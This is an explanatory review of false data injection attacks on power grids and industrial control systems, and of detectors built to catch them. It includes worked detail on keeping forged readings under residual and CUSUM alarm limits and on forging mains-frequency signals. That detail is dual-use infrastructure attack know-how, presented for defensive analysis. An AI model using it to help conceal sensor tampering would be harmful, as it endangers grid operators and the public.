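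Including physical equations in the network made its forgeries harder to detect. A network can learn to reproduce normal readings perfectly and still produce impossible ones when someone changes its internal values. Xiao and Weng give a toy example in which every valid reading is a square, such as 1 or 4, and the network stores its cube root. If someone lowers the stored value from 1 to −1, the network cubes it and returns −1, which is not the square of any real number. When the researchers removed the physical equations from their own network, its forgeries left larger residuals and the chi-squared test caught more of them.

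With the equations included, the forged readings reached the detectability limit on all six grids and at every false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 10%. They also passed a learned detector more often than they passed the chi-squared test. Xiao and Weng then varied the size of the false shift. The figures below use a 5% false-alarm rate, so genuine readings should pass 95% of the time.

| Size of the false shift, relative to the standard attack | Passed the chi-squared test | Passed the learned detector |
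|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

The paper's main theorem implies that the size of the shift shouldn't matter, but it assumes that the network reproduces every measurement exactly. Trained networks never do, so larger shifts are slightly easier to detect, as the table shows. At three times the standard size, an operator would get about eight alarms per hundred sets of readings instead of five. The attack also became easier to detect when the researchers cut the number of past measurements from 1,440 to 144, so limiting access to old data helps somewhat.

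### Adversaries who control only some meters

Few adversaries could rewrite every reading on a grid, so Xiao and Weng also tested one with access to only some meters on the 14-bus grid. As the adversary lost access to more meters, the share of attacks that passed the chi-squared test fell slowly, then sharply. It is hard to tell exactly where the sharp drop begins, because the paper describes 14 meters but reports results for up to 20.

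Islam, Kurban and colleagues studied partial access in more detail in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026). They simulated a 300-bus grid with a year of real hourly demand from PJM, which runs part of the US grid, and placed sensors at only 87 buses. The adversary could read and change the readings from between 10% and 100% of these sensors, but had no map of the grid and no access to the operator's detectors. The adversary's software learned from old readings roughly how power varies with voltage and angle. A separate network, trained to tell forged readings from genuine ones, helped make the forgeries look normal.

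The researchers measured harm as the share of demand that the operator's estimate puts in the wrong place. In the pipe example, reporting 5 and 2 instead of 3 and 4 creates two errors of 2, which add up to 57% of the total flow of 7, although the total is correct.

| Sensors the adversary controls | Passed learned detectors (average of ten) | Passed the chi-squared test | Demand in the wrong place |
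|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 87 | 82% | 82% | 16% |
| 26 of 87 | 88% | 87% | 20% |
| 52 of 87 | 89% | 88% | 23% |
| 87 of 87 | 78% | 77% | 31% |

Controlling more sensors mainly increased the harm and did not steadily improve concealment. On average, the attack misplaced about 4.1 gigawatts of demand but changed the estimated total by only about 15 megawatts in either direction. As with the protected third pipe, an operator who checked only total demand would have seen almost nothing wrong.

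Uncompromised sensors can still expose this attack. If the forged readings show more power leaving a bus, an uncompromised meter at the other end of the line should show more power arriving. When it doesn't, the mismatch adds to *J*. Islam and colleagues list three sources of extra residual: these mismatches, errors in what the adversary has learned about the grid, and inconsistencies among the forged readings themselves. But *J* adds up the errors from every meter, so a few small mismatches can be indistinguishable from normal errors.

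The researchers compared their attack with seven others, most of which achieved either stealth or impact but not both. One invented readings for each hour of the day without looking at the current ones. Its errors added up to 190% of total demand, but nearly every detector caught it. Another also ignored current readings. When it controlled every sensor, it passed the chi-squared test 96% of the time, but the learned detectors caught 88% of its forgeries. When it controlled only some sensors, it never passed the chi-squared test, because its invented values conflicted with the genuine readings from the others.

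Even a crude attack that scaled readings up or down by a random factor passed the single-meter residual test between 44% and 57% of the time. Some of the new attack's success may therefore come from how much error these tests tolerate. The crude attack did little harm, however. Islam and colleagues multiplied each attack's average harm by the share of forgeries that passed the learned detectors. Their own attack scored 18.7% and the next best 5.6%. This score is useful for ranking attacks, but because it multiplies averages, it doesn't show how often the same forgery was both harmful and undetected.

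Hoque and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about limited knowledge. On their linear 14-bus grid, an adversary who could make only part of the false data consistent was easier to detect than one who made no attempt at consistency. The residual returned to normal only when the adversary had complete knowledge. The results probably differ because the adversaries use incomplete knowledge differently. Hoque and colleagues' adversary adds large changes that only partly fit together, while the one in Islam and colleagues' study learns from past readings and keeps each forged value within its historical range. Partial knowledge seems to be dangerous mainly when the adversary keeps the changes small enough to fit what they know.

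### Detectors that learn from data

A machine-learning detector is limited by its inputs, though many operators and researchers hope it will catch what the residual test misses. Hoque and colleagues trained one detector on three kinds of attack, giving it simulated network features, the residuals from state estimation, or both. They set it to raise false alarms about 5% of the time, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance.

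| Information the detector reads | Disrupted messages, correct values | Clumsy false values | False values that fit *a* = *Hc* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Combining the two sources caught both simpler attacks, but it did nothing against the consistent one, because neither source contained any trace of it.

Recorded traffic from a real industrial network showed a similar pattern. The detector read only message headers, which give details such as sender and message type. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of replays, but only 11% of attacks that changed a value. The value is in the message body, so a better model that reads the same headers wouldn't find the change. At these detection rates, the detector would also have raised about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

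A detector that reads the measurements themselves has more information. The false state may be physically possible but unusual for that grid, and a model can learn the difference. On the simulated 14-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues trained such a detector on 1,200 normal sets of readings and 1,200 forged sets that fit *a* = *Hc*. It scored about 0.95 on macro-F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

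The detector did much worse when the adversary could see how it scored different forgeries and choose among them. In one test, its macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33, and every forged set of readings still fitted the linear grid equations. In a harder version, where some lines had no meters, the detector caught 26% of the forgeries. Retraining it on examples of these evasions raised that to 53%, but lowered its score on ordinary attacks from 0.89 to 0.84.

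Islam and colleagues trained their detectors on data that included labelled examples of all eight attacks, including the new one. Adding information about physical consistency helped greatly against simple attacks. Random scaling, for example, got past one detector 90% of the time, but got past a version with the physical information only 5% of the time. Against the new attack, even the best detector missed 74% of forgeries.

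Limits on the adversary also matter in concealment attacks, where an adversary disturbs a plant and alters sensor readings so that a detector raises no alarm. Erba (2023) studies these attacks in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Many of the detectors learn to reconstruct normal readings and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error is large, so this error is a learned version of the residual. Erba classifies adversaries by the data they have been able to learn from and the sensors they can change, and uses replay as the baseline.

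An adversary who can change only the water tank's level reading might replay yesterday's level, which wouldn't match today's flows. A detector that misses this replay isn't comparing the level with the flows, even if it takes in data from all three instruments. Erba's thesis similarly uses generic attacks to find out which kinds of consistency a detector verifies. It also looks for the smallest changes that evade a detector, and describes attacks on drones that deprive the flight controller of fresh sensor data without triggering the drones' anomaly detectors.

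Published scores can also make learned detectors look better than they are. On a dataset of recorded attacks, Hoque and colleagues' detector scored 0.96 when they shuffled half-second windows of data before dividing them into training and test sets. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so the training set contained close copies of many test windows. When they trained on earlier data and tested on later data, the average score fell to 0.88, and the worst was 0.77. Four other types of model showed similar drops. Even these lower scores may be too high, because each kind of attack came from a separate recording session and a model may have learned to recognise the session rather than the attack.

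### How realistic these attacks are

Critics can fairly say that this research assumes adversaries with a lot of access and knowledge. To use *a* = *Hc*, an adversary must change several meters in a coordinated way and know how they relate. The exact AC version also requires knowing the current state. El Mrabet and Ranganathan note that outsiders would find it hard in practice to obtain the same state estimate as the operator. Someone with that much access may also have simpler options. For example, the attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 took over operators' computers and opened circuit breakers directly.

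The recent studies weaken the objection about knowledge more than the one about access. Xiao and Weng's adversary needs past measurements instead of line data, and they note that utilities already send measurements to outside analytics companies. Information about which buses connect to each other can also be public, and using it made the neural network much faster to train in their tests. But the adversary still has to change the live readings. In Islam and colleagues' simulation, that means controlling nine of 87 sensors at once, each representing a measuring site with several instruments. A shared gateway or control centre would make that much easier.

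The evidence also comes almost entirely from simulation. Xiao and Weng, like Hoque and colleagues, cite real incidents such as Stuxnet or the Ukrainian outages to show that intruders can reach industrial systems, but in none of the cases they cite did an adversary move a grid's state estimate while keeping its residual normal. Hoque and colleagues' recorded data included false data injection, and their detector caught every example in one test. But those injections made the electric current fluctuate far more than usual, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch carefully matched readings.

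Simulation could make the attacks look either easier or harder than they would be on a real grid. Hoque and colleagues generated demand artificially and gave every meter the same typical error. A real operator's model may contain wrong line data or still show a switch as closed just after someone has opened it. An attacker who learned from the same flawed model might forge readings that conflict with those from untampered meters. But the model's flaws also produce residuals when there is no attack, and if the operator raises the alarm limit to avoid false alarms, larger discrepancies in forged data can go undetected.

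The algebra doesn't depend on a simulation. If an adversary can change the necessary readings in a linear system and knows *H*, the operator cannot catch the forgery by tuning the residual test. To detect it, the operator needs readings the adversary can't change, or information the residual doesn't use, such as how the estimate has moved over time.

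## What can expose forged data that agrees with every other source?

An intruder who controls the tank's gateway can make the level and flow readings agree with each other, but may not know the exact command the controller has just sent to the pump. Several defences rely on something the forger doesn't know or can't reproduce. Each stops working once the forger can learn or reproduce what it relies on, which is much easier for some defences than for others.

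### Secret variations in the commands

In physical watermarking, the controller adds small random changes to its commands and looks for their effects in the readings. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). They showed that without it, a replayed recording of steady operation soon raises no more alarms than live readings do in some control systems, because the recording shows the normal operation that the controller expects.

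Suppose the controller is holding the tank near 2.00 m. Each minute it chooses at random whether to raise or lower the inflow by 0.1 cubic metres a minute, which moves the level by 1 cm. To check the readings, it averages the minute-by-minute changes in level, reversing the sign for each minute in which it lowered the inflow.

| Minute | Secret change to inflow | Change in live level | Change in replayed level |
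|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | +1.2 cm | −0.9 cm |
| 2 | Down | −0.8 cm | −1.1 cm |
| 3 | Down | −1.1 cm | +1.0 cm |
| 4 | Up | +0.9 cm | +1.1 cm |
| Average after reversing signs | | 1.0 cm | 0.1 cm |

Replaying yesterday's data fails because the data contains the effects of yesterday's random choices, which are unrelated to today's. A frozen reading would average exactly zero.

Real readings may be much noisier than these. If each minute's change has a typical error of 2 cm, the controller needs about 64 minutes of readings to tell a live average of 1 cm from a replayed average of zero with roughly 2% false alarms, but the tank can overflow in 20 minutes. Doubling the secret changes to 0.2 cubic metres a minute cuts the wait to 16 minutes, but the pump works harder and the level strays further from its target. Mo and Sinopoli measured this loss of performance as a weighted total of squared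 control effort and squared deviations from the target. The loss rises with the square of the size of the changes, so making the test four times as fast also makes the loss four times as large.

An adversary who can read the commands as they go out can defeat the watermark by calculating the effect of each change and adding it to the forged readings. Stuxnet's code ran on the controllers, so it could have done this with any watermark they produced. To prevent this, the random choices would have had to come from a device that the malware didn't control.

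A forger can also pass the averaging test by adding a growing error to the live readings. The reported level still responds to every secret change, because the genuine response is still in the data. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2017) adds a second test, which checks whether the unexplained variation in the readings matches the amount expected from the plant's natural noise. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, in a linear system, a forger who doesn't know the watermark and keeps passing both tests can add only errors whose average power shrinks to zero over time. This is a strong guarantee for a plant that runs for years, but it doesn't rule out large errors during a short attack, and a forger may need only 20 minutes.

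### Changing the grid so that the forger's model goes stale

An operator can make the forger's knowledge out of date by changing how the readings relate to one another. Researchers call this moving-target defence. On some power lines, for example, operators can adjust the reactance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle between the two ends.

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how such a change alters the relations. Three identical lines connect three buses in a triangle. The angle differences around the triangle must cancel out, so the flow on line 1–2, minus the flow on line 1–3, plus the flow on line 2–3, is zero. If the reactance of line 1–2 is halved, its flow counts half as much in the sum. The table adds invented flows in megawatts and a forger who always adds 10 to the first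 two readings.

| | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Sum around the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows before the change | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30 − 50 + 20 = 0 |
| Forged flows before the change | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 − 60 + 20 = 0 |
| True flows after the change | 36 | 44 | 26 | 18 − 44 + 26 = 0 |
| Forged flows after the change | 46 | 54 | 26 | 23 − 54 + 26 = −5 |

The same supply and demand now produce different flows, so the old forgery leaves a mismatch of 5 megawatts. But a forger who instead adds 10 to the readings for lines 1–3 and 2–3 would go undetected before and after the change, because the operator didn't adjust either line. Adjusting more lines doesn't remove the problem in a grid this small. The readings that fit the old settings form a plane in three-dimensional space, as do those that fit the new settings. Two such planes always share a straight line, and forgeries along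 it fit both settings.

Larger grids can have the same gap. The standard 14-bus test grid has 20 lines and 13 unknown angles. If line flows are the only readings, at least six independent kinds of forgery remain undetectable after any single change of reactances in the linear model (13 + 13 − 20 = 6). The operator can still choose reactances that expose the most harmful forgeries.

A forger who can see the live readings can also notice the change, because the true flows now give 36 − 44 + 26 = 18 under the old relation. The forger then knows to stop and relearn. Researchers have designed "hidden" changes, in which the new settings are chosen to keep the flows as they were. Frequent changes also help, because they leave the forger less data to learn from. But Xiao and Weng's attack used 1,440 sets of readings, which take a day to collect at one set a minute, so a weekly change would leave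 the forger plenty of time. An intruder in the control centre can look up the new settings and doesn't need to relearn anything.

The defence also affects the grid's normal operation. In the example, line 1–2 carries 20% more power after the change, which may increase losses or bring the line closer to its limit.

### Loops that a learned forgery doesn't quite close

Even if the operator changes nothing, a forger who learns the grid's relations from old readings will learn them slightly wrong. The operator can use the grid's loops to find those errors. The method in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) requires the operator to know which lines form each loop, but not their exact reactances.

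For each loop, the software uses past readings to find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the flows closest to zero. In the triangle before the change, it would find weights in the proportion 1, −1 and 1. It then applies the weights to new readings and treats a sum far from zero as a sign of forgery. The number of independent loops in a grid is the number of lines minus the number of buses, plus one, so the 14-bus grid has seven.

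Short loops work better because they have fewer weights to estimate. For a loop of *k* lines and *T* past sets of readings, the expected squared error is the meters' noise variance multiplied by 1 + (*k* − 1)/(*T* − *k*). With 20 sets of readings, the expected squared error is about 12% above the noise variance for a loop of three lines and 90% above it for a loop of ten.

The researchers simulated four grids with demand data from a Pittsburgh utility and meter noise of 0.02 per unit, which is 2% of the grid's reference power. They tested four attacks that learn from past data. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. The middle column is for a detector that learns relations from the same data without information about where the loops are, and the last column is for a neural network that flags unusual sequences.

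| Grid | Loop detector | Same data, no loop map | Sequence network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 44.2–50.4 | 30.2–31.8 | 34.0–56.2 |
| 30 buses | 91.8–95.7 | 57.0–60.2 | 57.5–60.2 |
| 57 buses | 98.5–99.0 | 71.7–76.0 | 43.5–55.6 |
| 118 buses | 99.5–100 | 94.3–99.0 | 51.9–56.2 |

The loop map made the biggest difference on the two middle-sized grids. On the largest grid, the detector without it was already nearly as good. On the smallest, the loop detector performed poorly, and the sequence network beat it on two of the four attacks. An F1 score of 50 could mean, for example, that a detector catches half the attacks and half its alarms are false, but it doesn't show how often the detector would raise an alarm on an ordinary day. The method sets its alarm limit by dividing the observed scores into a high group and a low group, which makes sense when the data contain an attack. A live system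 would need another rule for the long periods without attacks.

One of the four attacks is also a doubtful test. It runs the readings through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds them, then enlarges whatever the network failed to rebuild. The paper argues that the ordinary residual test misses changes to this part. In the linear model, however, the residual test misses only changes that fit the grid's equations, and the part the network fails to rebuild mostly doesn't fit them. The other three attacks come from earlier research and produced similar scores, so the results don't depend on this one.

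The loop detector fails against a forger who knows the grid's exact equations, because the consistent additions described in the previous section (*a* = *Hc*) leave every loop sum unchanged. It also cannot check networks that branch out from a single supply point without forming loops, as many local distribution networks do.

### Small forgeries and null-space alignment

The null-space paper, from the same team, addresses forgeries that barely change the readings. Some errors in the estimated state have very little effect on any meter, so an adversary can introduce a large error with changes that look like noise. In one simulation, such an attack moved the estimated state by more than 5% while the residual error stayed near 0.00005.

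The detector learns from past readings which combinations of meter readings normally stay close to zero, and scores new readings by how far they depart from that pattern. The triangle's loop sum is one such combination. Li and colleagues argue that rescaling each meter separately, as analysts often do, can spoil this comparison because it changes the relations between meters. The researchers instead divide all the readings from one moment by a single number. Flows of 30, 50 and 20 might become 3, 5 and 2, which still sum to zero around the loop. The researchers then subtract the average over the period so that the grid's usual operating level doesn't affect the score.

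They tested this on simulated grids of 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses with meter noise of 0.005 per unit. Their comparison with other detectors plots alarm scores over time but doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates. In those plots, the new detector's score rose during the attack on all four grids. Two neural networks did about as well on the 14-bus grid but raised false alarms on the larger ones, and a simpler outlier detector failed on all four. The new method worked up to noise of about 0.01 per unit, which the paper describes as typical of phasor measurement units. Above that level, it no longer reliably distinguished the attack from normal variation.

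They also worked out how precise a forger's model must be to escape detection. The part of a forgery that breaks the grid's relations is proportional to the size of the forgery times the noise in the forger's data, divided by the square root of the number of past readings. A forgery twice as large therefore needs four times as much data to stay equally well hidden. This favours the defender, but a forger with a long archive can still bring the detectable part below the noise, and a forger with the exact equations can do so without an archive.

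Detectors of this kind can conflict with moving-target defence. When the operator halves the reactance of line 1–2, the true flows give 18 under the old relation, which looks like an attack. The software has to learn the new relations after every such change and whenever a line is switched off. If a forger starts at that moment, the software could learn from the forged data too.

### Readings with too little noise

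A forger who replaces readings with generated ones has to imitate the meters' random errors as well as satisfy the grid's equations. Suppose a meter has recorded 99, 100 and 101 megawatts when everything else looked the same. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by always outputting 100, which leaves out the random error. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) show in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that generated readings can therefore fit the grid's equations more closely than real readings do.

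The standard test can't catch forged data that agrees with every other source, because it raises an alarm only when the residual total *J* is too large. With one spare measurement, as in the example of the three pipes, a *J* near zero is common even for genuine readings. But the 14-bus grid in this study has 68 measurements and 27 unknowns, which leaves 41 spare, and the median *J* for genuine readings was 40.2. The medians for the three kinds of generated readings were much lower, between 1.9 and 10.0.

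The remedy is to add a lower alarm limit. Liu and colleagues set both limits from 1,200 sets of normal readings, so that about 2.5% of genuine values would fall outside each one. On the 14-bus grid, the limits for *J* were 25.0 and 59.7. The table shows the share of forgeries that each test detected.

| Grid | How the readings were generated | Standard test | Test with two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
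| 14 buses | Network that fills in the rest from a few readings | 3% | 93% |
| 14 buses | Autoencoder | 1% | 89% |
| 14 buses | Two competing networks | 5% | 92% |
| 118 buses | Network that fills in the rest from a few readings | 4% | 99% |
| 118 buses | Autoencoder | 5% | 99% |
| 118 buses | Two competing networks | 2% | 99% |

The false-alarm rate was about 4% on both grids, slightly below the standard test's. This is a large improvement for a calculation that takes less than a millionth of a second, but an operator who ran it every minute would still get nearly 60 false alarms a day.

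The results depend on the kind of noise. When meter errors had unusual distributions or were correlated with one another, detection of the autoencoder's forgeries on the 14-bus grid fell to between 70% and 88%, with false alarms of 4% to 6%. A classifier that used every meter's residual and 100 labelled examples each of normal and forged readings kept detection near 99%, but its false alarms rose to between 6% and 10%. Ordinary outlier detectors given the same residuals caught almost none of the forgeries, because they flag points far from the normal ones and these forgeries are unusually close to the centre.

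A forger might stop training the network early, while its own errors still make up for the missing noise. In tests on the 14-bus grid, detection dipped, to 61% for the autoencoder, but the forgeries at that stage varied so much that many still fell outside the limits. Once the standard test had stopped catching the forgeries, the test with two limits caught at least 73% of them.

Adding artificial noise of the right size is a more obvious way to evade the test. Liu and colleagues leave attackers who adapt this way to future work, and the autoencoder attack in the loop study already adds some random noise. Replayed readings also pass, because they contain real meter errors. So does a consistent change added to live readings, because it leaves *J* unchanged.

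Missing noise may also explain why Xiao and Weng's smallest forgeries passed the standard test slightly more often than genuine readings should. Their residuals were probably too small, but the difference is so slight that setting a minimum residual might not catch many of them.

### What mains frequency can date

The operator can also ask for evidence from outside the measurements. Mains electricity alternates at about 60 cycles a second in the United States and 50 in Europe and most of Asia. The frequency falls slightly when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. In the United States it usually stays within 0.02 cycles a second of its target. The fluctuations are nearly the same everywhere on one interconnected grid.

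Audio and video equipment can pick up this frequency, for example as a faint hum. Investigators can extract it from each second of a recording and slide the resulting curve along a log of past frequencies until the two match, which gives the time of the recording. An edit shows up as a jump in the curve.

*ANCHOR-Grid* (Hatami, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same signal to authenticate live data from power equipment. Each message contains the equipment's readings, a timestamp and ten seconds of mains frequency, measured once a second. The sender also computes a hash covering the readings and the frequency values. The server calculates the correlation between those frequency values and its own measurements. A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall exactly in step, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. The server rejects the message if the correlation is below 0.8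 or the hash is wrong.

The researchers tested the system on a microgrid, a small local power network, simulated with video-game software. They assumed the attacker knew the system and held its keys but didn't know the frequency values for each message.

| Test | Forgeries detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| One forged message per 500 genuine ones | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| One forged message per 50 genuine ones | 97.5% | 1.5% |
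| Altered bytes in the message | 100% | 0% |
| 5% of messages lost | 90% | 3% |
| Large variations in message timing | 88% | 4% |

The system also caught 94% of replays that were 5 seconds old and 98.5% of those 120 seconds old. With 5% noise in the frequency values, it caught 96.5% of forgeries. With 20% noise, it caught 88%, although the paper's results table lists 85%.

The headline figures look less impressive given how rare forgeries are. With one forgery per 500 genuine messages, a false-positive rate of 0.2% produces one false alarm for each forgery, so only about half the alarms would be right. The paper reports that 99.8% were right, which can't be true of that mix of messages. It also reports that the correlation for replayed values never exceeded 0.7. If so, a cutoff of 0.8 should have caught every replay, including the 6% of 5-second-old replays that got through.

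Some of the forgeries were also crude. For example, the researchers reversed the text of some messages before hashing them, which the hash check can catch without using the mains frequency. There seems to be no independent replication. A 2026 survey by Hatami and colleagues uses the system as its case study, but the two papers share authors.

A ten-second window is also short. If the ten values were independent, two unrelated windows would reach a correlation of 0.8 about once in 370 tries. Mains frequency changes smoothly, so chance matches should be more common than that. A longer window would make them rarer but delay the check.

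### Forging the mains signal

Anyone on the same grid can measure the frequency signal live, so an adversary doesn't have to generate it. This makes the claim that nobody can artificially generate the signal the most doubtful one in the paper. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have access to the signal. Their sensor feeds a scaled-down mains voltage into the audio input of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and they show that recordings from two cities 180 miles apart match.

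The paper assumes that the adversary holds the tank's keys. If the adversary also plugs in a similar sensor somewhere in the region, they can send a level of 2.00 m with the current frequency values and a correct hash, and the server will accept it. The researchers add a device identifier to each message, but this doesn't stop an adversary who knows the identifier and holds the keys. Their tests excluded this attack by assuming that the adversary didn't have the frequency values.

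A match is therefore evidence that someone assembled the message recently, using a signal from the right grid. It does not show which device sent the message or whether the reading is true. A compromised gateway would pass the check by using its own sensor, and a thermometer warmed with a hairdryer would still report the correct frequency along with a false temperature.

The check is still useful against adversaries who have only old recordings or who work from another grid without a live feed. It also gives the operator a source of time that doesn't depend on satellites, so a GPS spoofer can't shift it. The check is too slow for the fastest control loops, but Hatami and colleagues suggest it could help authenticate operators' commands or test sensors during installation.

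## How much harm can be done before an alarm?

The watermark test on the tank's pump could need 64 minutes of readings, but the tank can overflow in 20 minutes, so the alarm could come too late even if the test works as designed.

Detection delay runs from the first forged reading to the alarm. Response time runs from the alarm until someone or something stops the harm. Time to harm runs from the first forged reading to the damage. A defence prevents the damage only if detection delay plus response time is shorter than time to harm. If an operator needs 8 minutes to reach the pump and switch it off, an alarm after 7 minutes means the pump is off after 15 minutes, in time to save the tank. An alarm after 13 minutes means the pump is off after 21 minutes, which is too late.

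Making the test more sensitive shortens the delay, but it also shortens the average time between false alarms.

### Adding up small discrepancies

Suppose the tank's software checks the level once a minute. It calculates the rise over that minute from the flow meter readings and subtracts the rise shown by the level sensor. When the readings are genuine, this difference, called the residual, averages zero, with random errors of typically 0.03 m that are independent from one minute to the next. When the adversary freezes the level reading and the water rises 0.05 m a minute, the residual averages 0.05 m.

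A test that checks one residual at a time needs a threshold of about 0.117 m to limit false alarms to one every two weeks. The frozen reading produces a residual that large in only about 1% of minutes, so the tank overflows without an alarm roughly three times in four.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. *S* starts at zero, and after each residual *r* the software calculates *S* = max(0, *S* + *r* − *k*). It raises an alarm when *S* reaches a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary errors from building up, and the floor at zero stops a long quiet period from offsetting a later attack. With *k* = 0.025 m and *h* = 0.15 m, a frozen reading might produce this sequence:

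| Minute | Residual *r* | *r* − *k* | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.015 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.065 | 0.170 (alarm) |

None of these residuals would have triggered the single-reading test.

The method comes from industrial quality control. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) credits it to Page, who measured the risk of false alarms by the average number of readings before one occurs. Siegmund's approximation gives that average, and *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it because it is simple:

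average number of readings = (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average residual minus *k*, and *b* is *h* plus 1.166, all in units of the typical error. For the tank, *b* is 0.15/0.03 + 1.166, or about 6.17. Without an attack, Δ is −0.025/0.03, or −0.83, and the formula gives about 20,900 minutes (14.5 days) between false alarms. With the frozen reading, Δ is +0.83 and the alarm comes after 6.7 minutes on average, which leaves about 13 minutes to stop the pump.

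The table shows what happens when the operator changes *h* and keeps *k* fixed. The last column is for a slower attack, in which the water rises 0.02 m a minute.

| Limit *h* | Average time between false alarms | Delay at 0.05 m a minute | Delay at 0.02 m a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 m | 12 hours | 4 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 0.12 m | 2.7 days | 5 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 0.15 m | 14.5 days | 7 minutes | 86 minutes |
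| 0.18 m | 77 days | 8 minutes | 135 minutes |

Each 3 cm added to the limit makes false alarms at least five times rarer. It delays detection of the fast attack by just over a minute, but can delay detection of the slow one by more than half an hour.

### Why the slower attack succeeds

An adversary can produce the slower rise through the controller, which tries to hold the level at 2.00 m. Each minute the adversary subtracts another 2 cm from the reported level, and the controller pumps in enough water to make up the difference. The reported level stays near 2.00 m while the true level rises 2 cm a minute, and the water overflows after 50 minutes.

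The flow meters register the extra water, so the residual averages 0.02 m. But that is less than *k*, so *S* tends to fall back towards zero and reaches *h* only through a run of chance errors. Reaching *h* takes 86 minutes on average. Perhaps four in ten attacks would trigger an alarm before the overflow, but most would succeed.

The operator can tune the test to slower attacks. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting *k* to half the shift gives the shortest average delay for that shift at a given false-alarm interval, but that a small *k* makes the test slower to detect large shifts. All three settings below give about one false alarm every two weeks.

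| Rise per minute | Time to overflow | Delay with *k* = 0.025, *h* = 0.15 | Delay with *k* = 0.010, *h* = 0.345 | Delay with *k* = 0.005, *h* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 20 minutes | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.02 m | 50 minutes | 86 minutes | 34 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 0.01 m | 100 minutes | 16 hours | 160 minutes | 109 minutes |

The middle setting catches both attacks described so far, but an adversary can slow down again. An attack at half the speed takes twice as long to do its harm, but a test tuned to it needs roughly four times as many readings, because averaging reduces random error only by the square root of the number of readings. Below some speed, the attack does its harm before the alarm at any setting. For this tank, that speed is a little over 0.01 m a minute, even if the operator responds instantly.

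Ordinary measurement errors also limit how small *k* can be. The inlet meter described earlier, which reads 1% too high, adds a steady 0.002 m a minute to the residual. This would cut the time between false alarms from two weeks to about one week with *k* = 0.025, and to about two days with *k* = 0.005.

Changing the plant can help more than changing the test, but some changes also make attacks harder to detect. A smaller pump lengthens the time to harm but shrinks the residual, so a 20-minute attack that the test detects becomes a 50-minute attack that it misses. Another metre of space above the water doubles the time to harm without making the attack harder to detect.

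### Averages and deadlines

An average delay of 7 minutes is a poor guide to how often the alarm will be late. Fewer than 3% of frozen-reading attacks would go undetected for more than 15 minutes. An operator who needs 5 minutes to respond would therefore save the tank at least 97% of the time, if the assumptions about noise are right.

*OT-DETECT* (2026) builds this kind of deadline into a detector for industrial systems. Its designers choose *δ*, the permitted chance of missing an attack by the deadline, then calculate how many readings the deadline must allow. That number is at least (*θh* + log(1/*δ*)) / *c*, where *θ* is a positive constant from the proof and *c* is smaller for attacks that are harder to tell from normal operation. Cutting *δ* from 5% to 0.5% adds 2.3/*c* readings. Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer and lengthens the deadline, as it does for the tank. When *c* is small,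 there may be no setting that meets both the false-alarm target and the plant's required deadline.

The deadline also depends on the type of test. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) compared CUSUM with its main alternative, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change instead of using only the most likely one. CUSUM had the shorter worst-case delay. Shiryaev-Roberts had the shorter average delay when the change came long after monitoring began, which is more likely in a plant that runs for years before anyone attacks it. Both comparisons assume that the change has a fixed size, but an attacker can adjust the size to the test.

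### The worst attack that never triggers an alarm

An adversary who knows *k* and *h* can avoid the alarm entirely if they can also see the flow readings and set the reported level, because they can then choose every residual exactly. They can let *S* rise to just under 0.15 m and then keep each residual at 0.025 m, which holds *S* constant. After *n* minutes the gap between the true and reported levels is about 0.15 + 0.025*n* metres, so it reaches 1 m after 34 minutes without raising an alarm. With *k* = 0.010 and *h* = 0.345, the same attack takes about 66 minutes.

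A detector's success rate can't be used to compare detectors against this adversary, because it is always zero. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes measuring the largest error per minute that the adversary can cause without an alarm. For each detector setting, the paper plots this error against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less damage for the same average time between false alarms.

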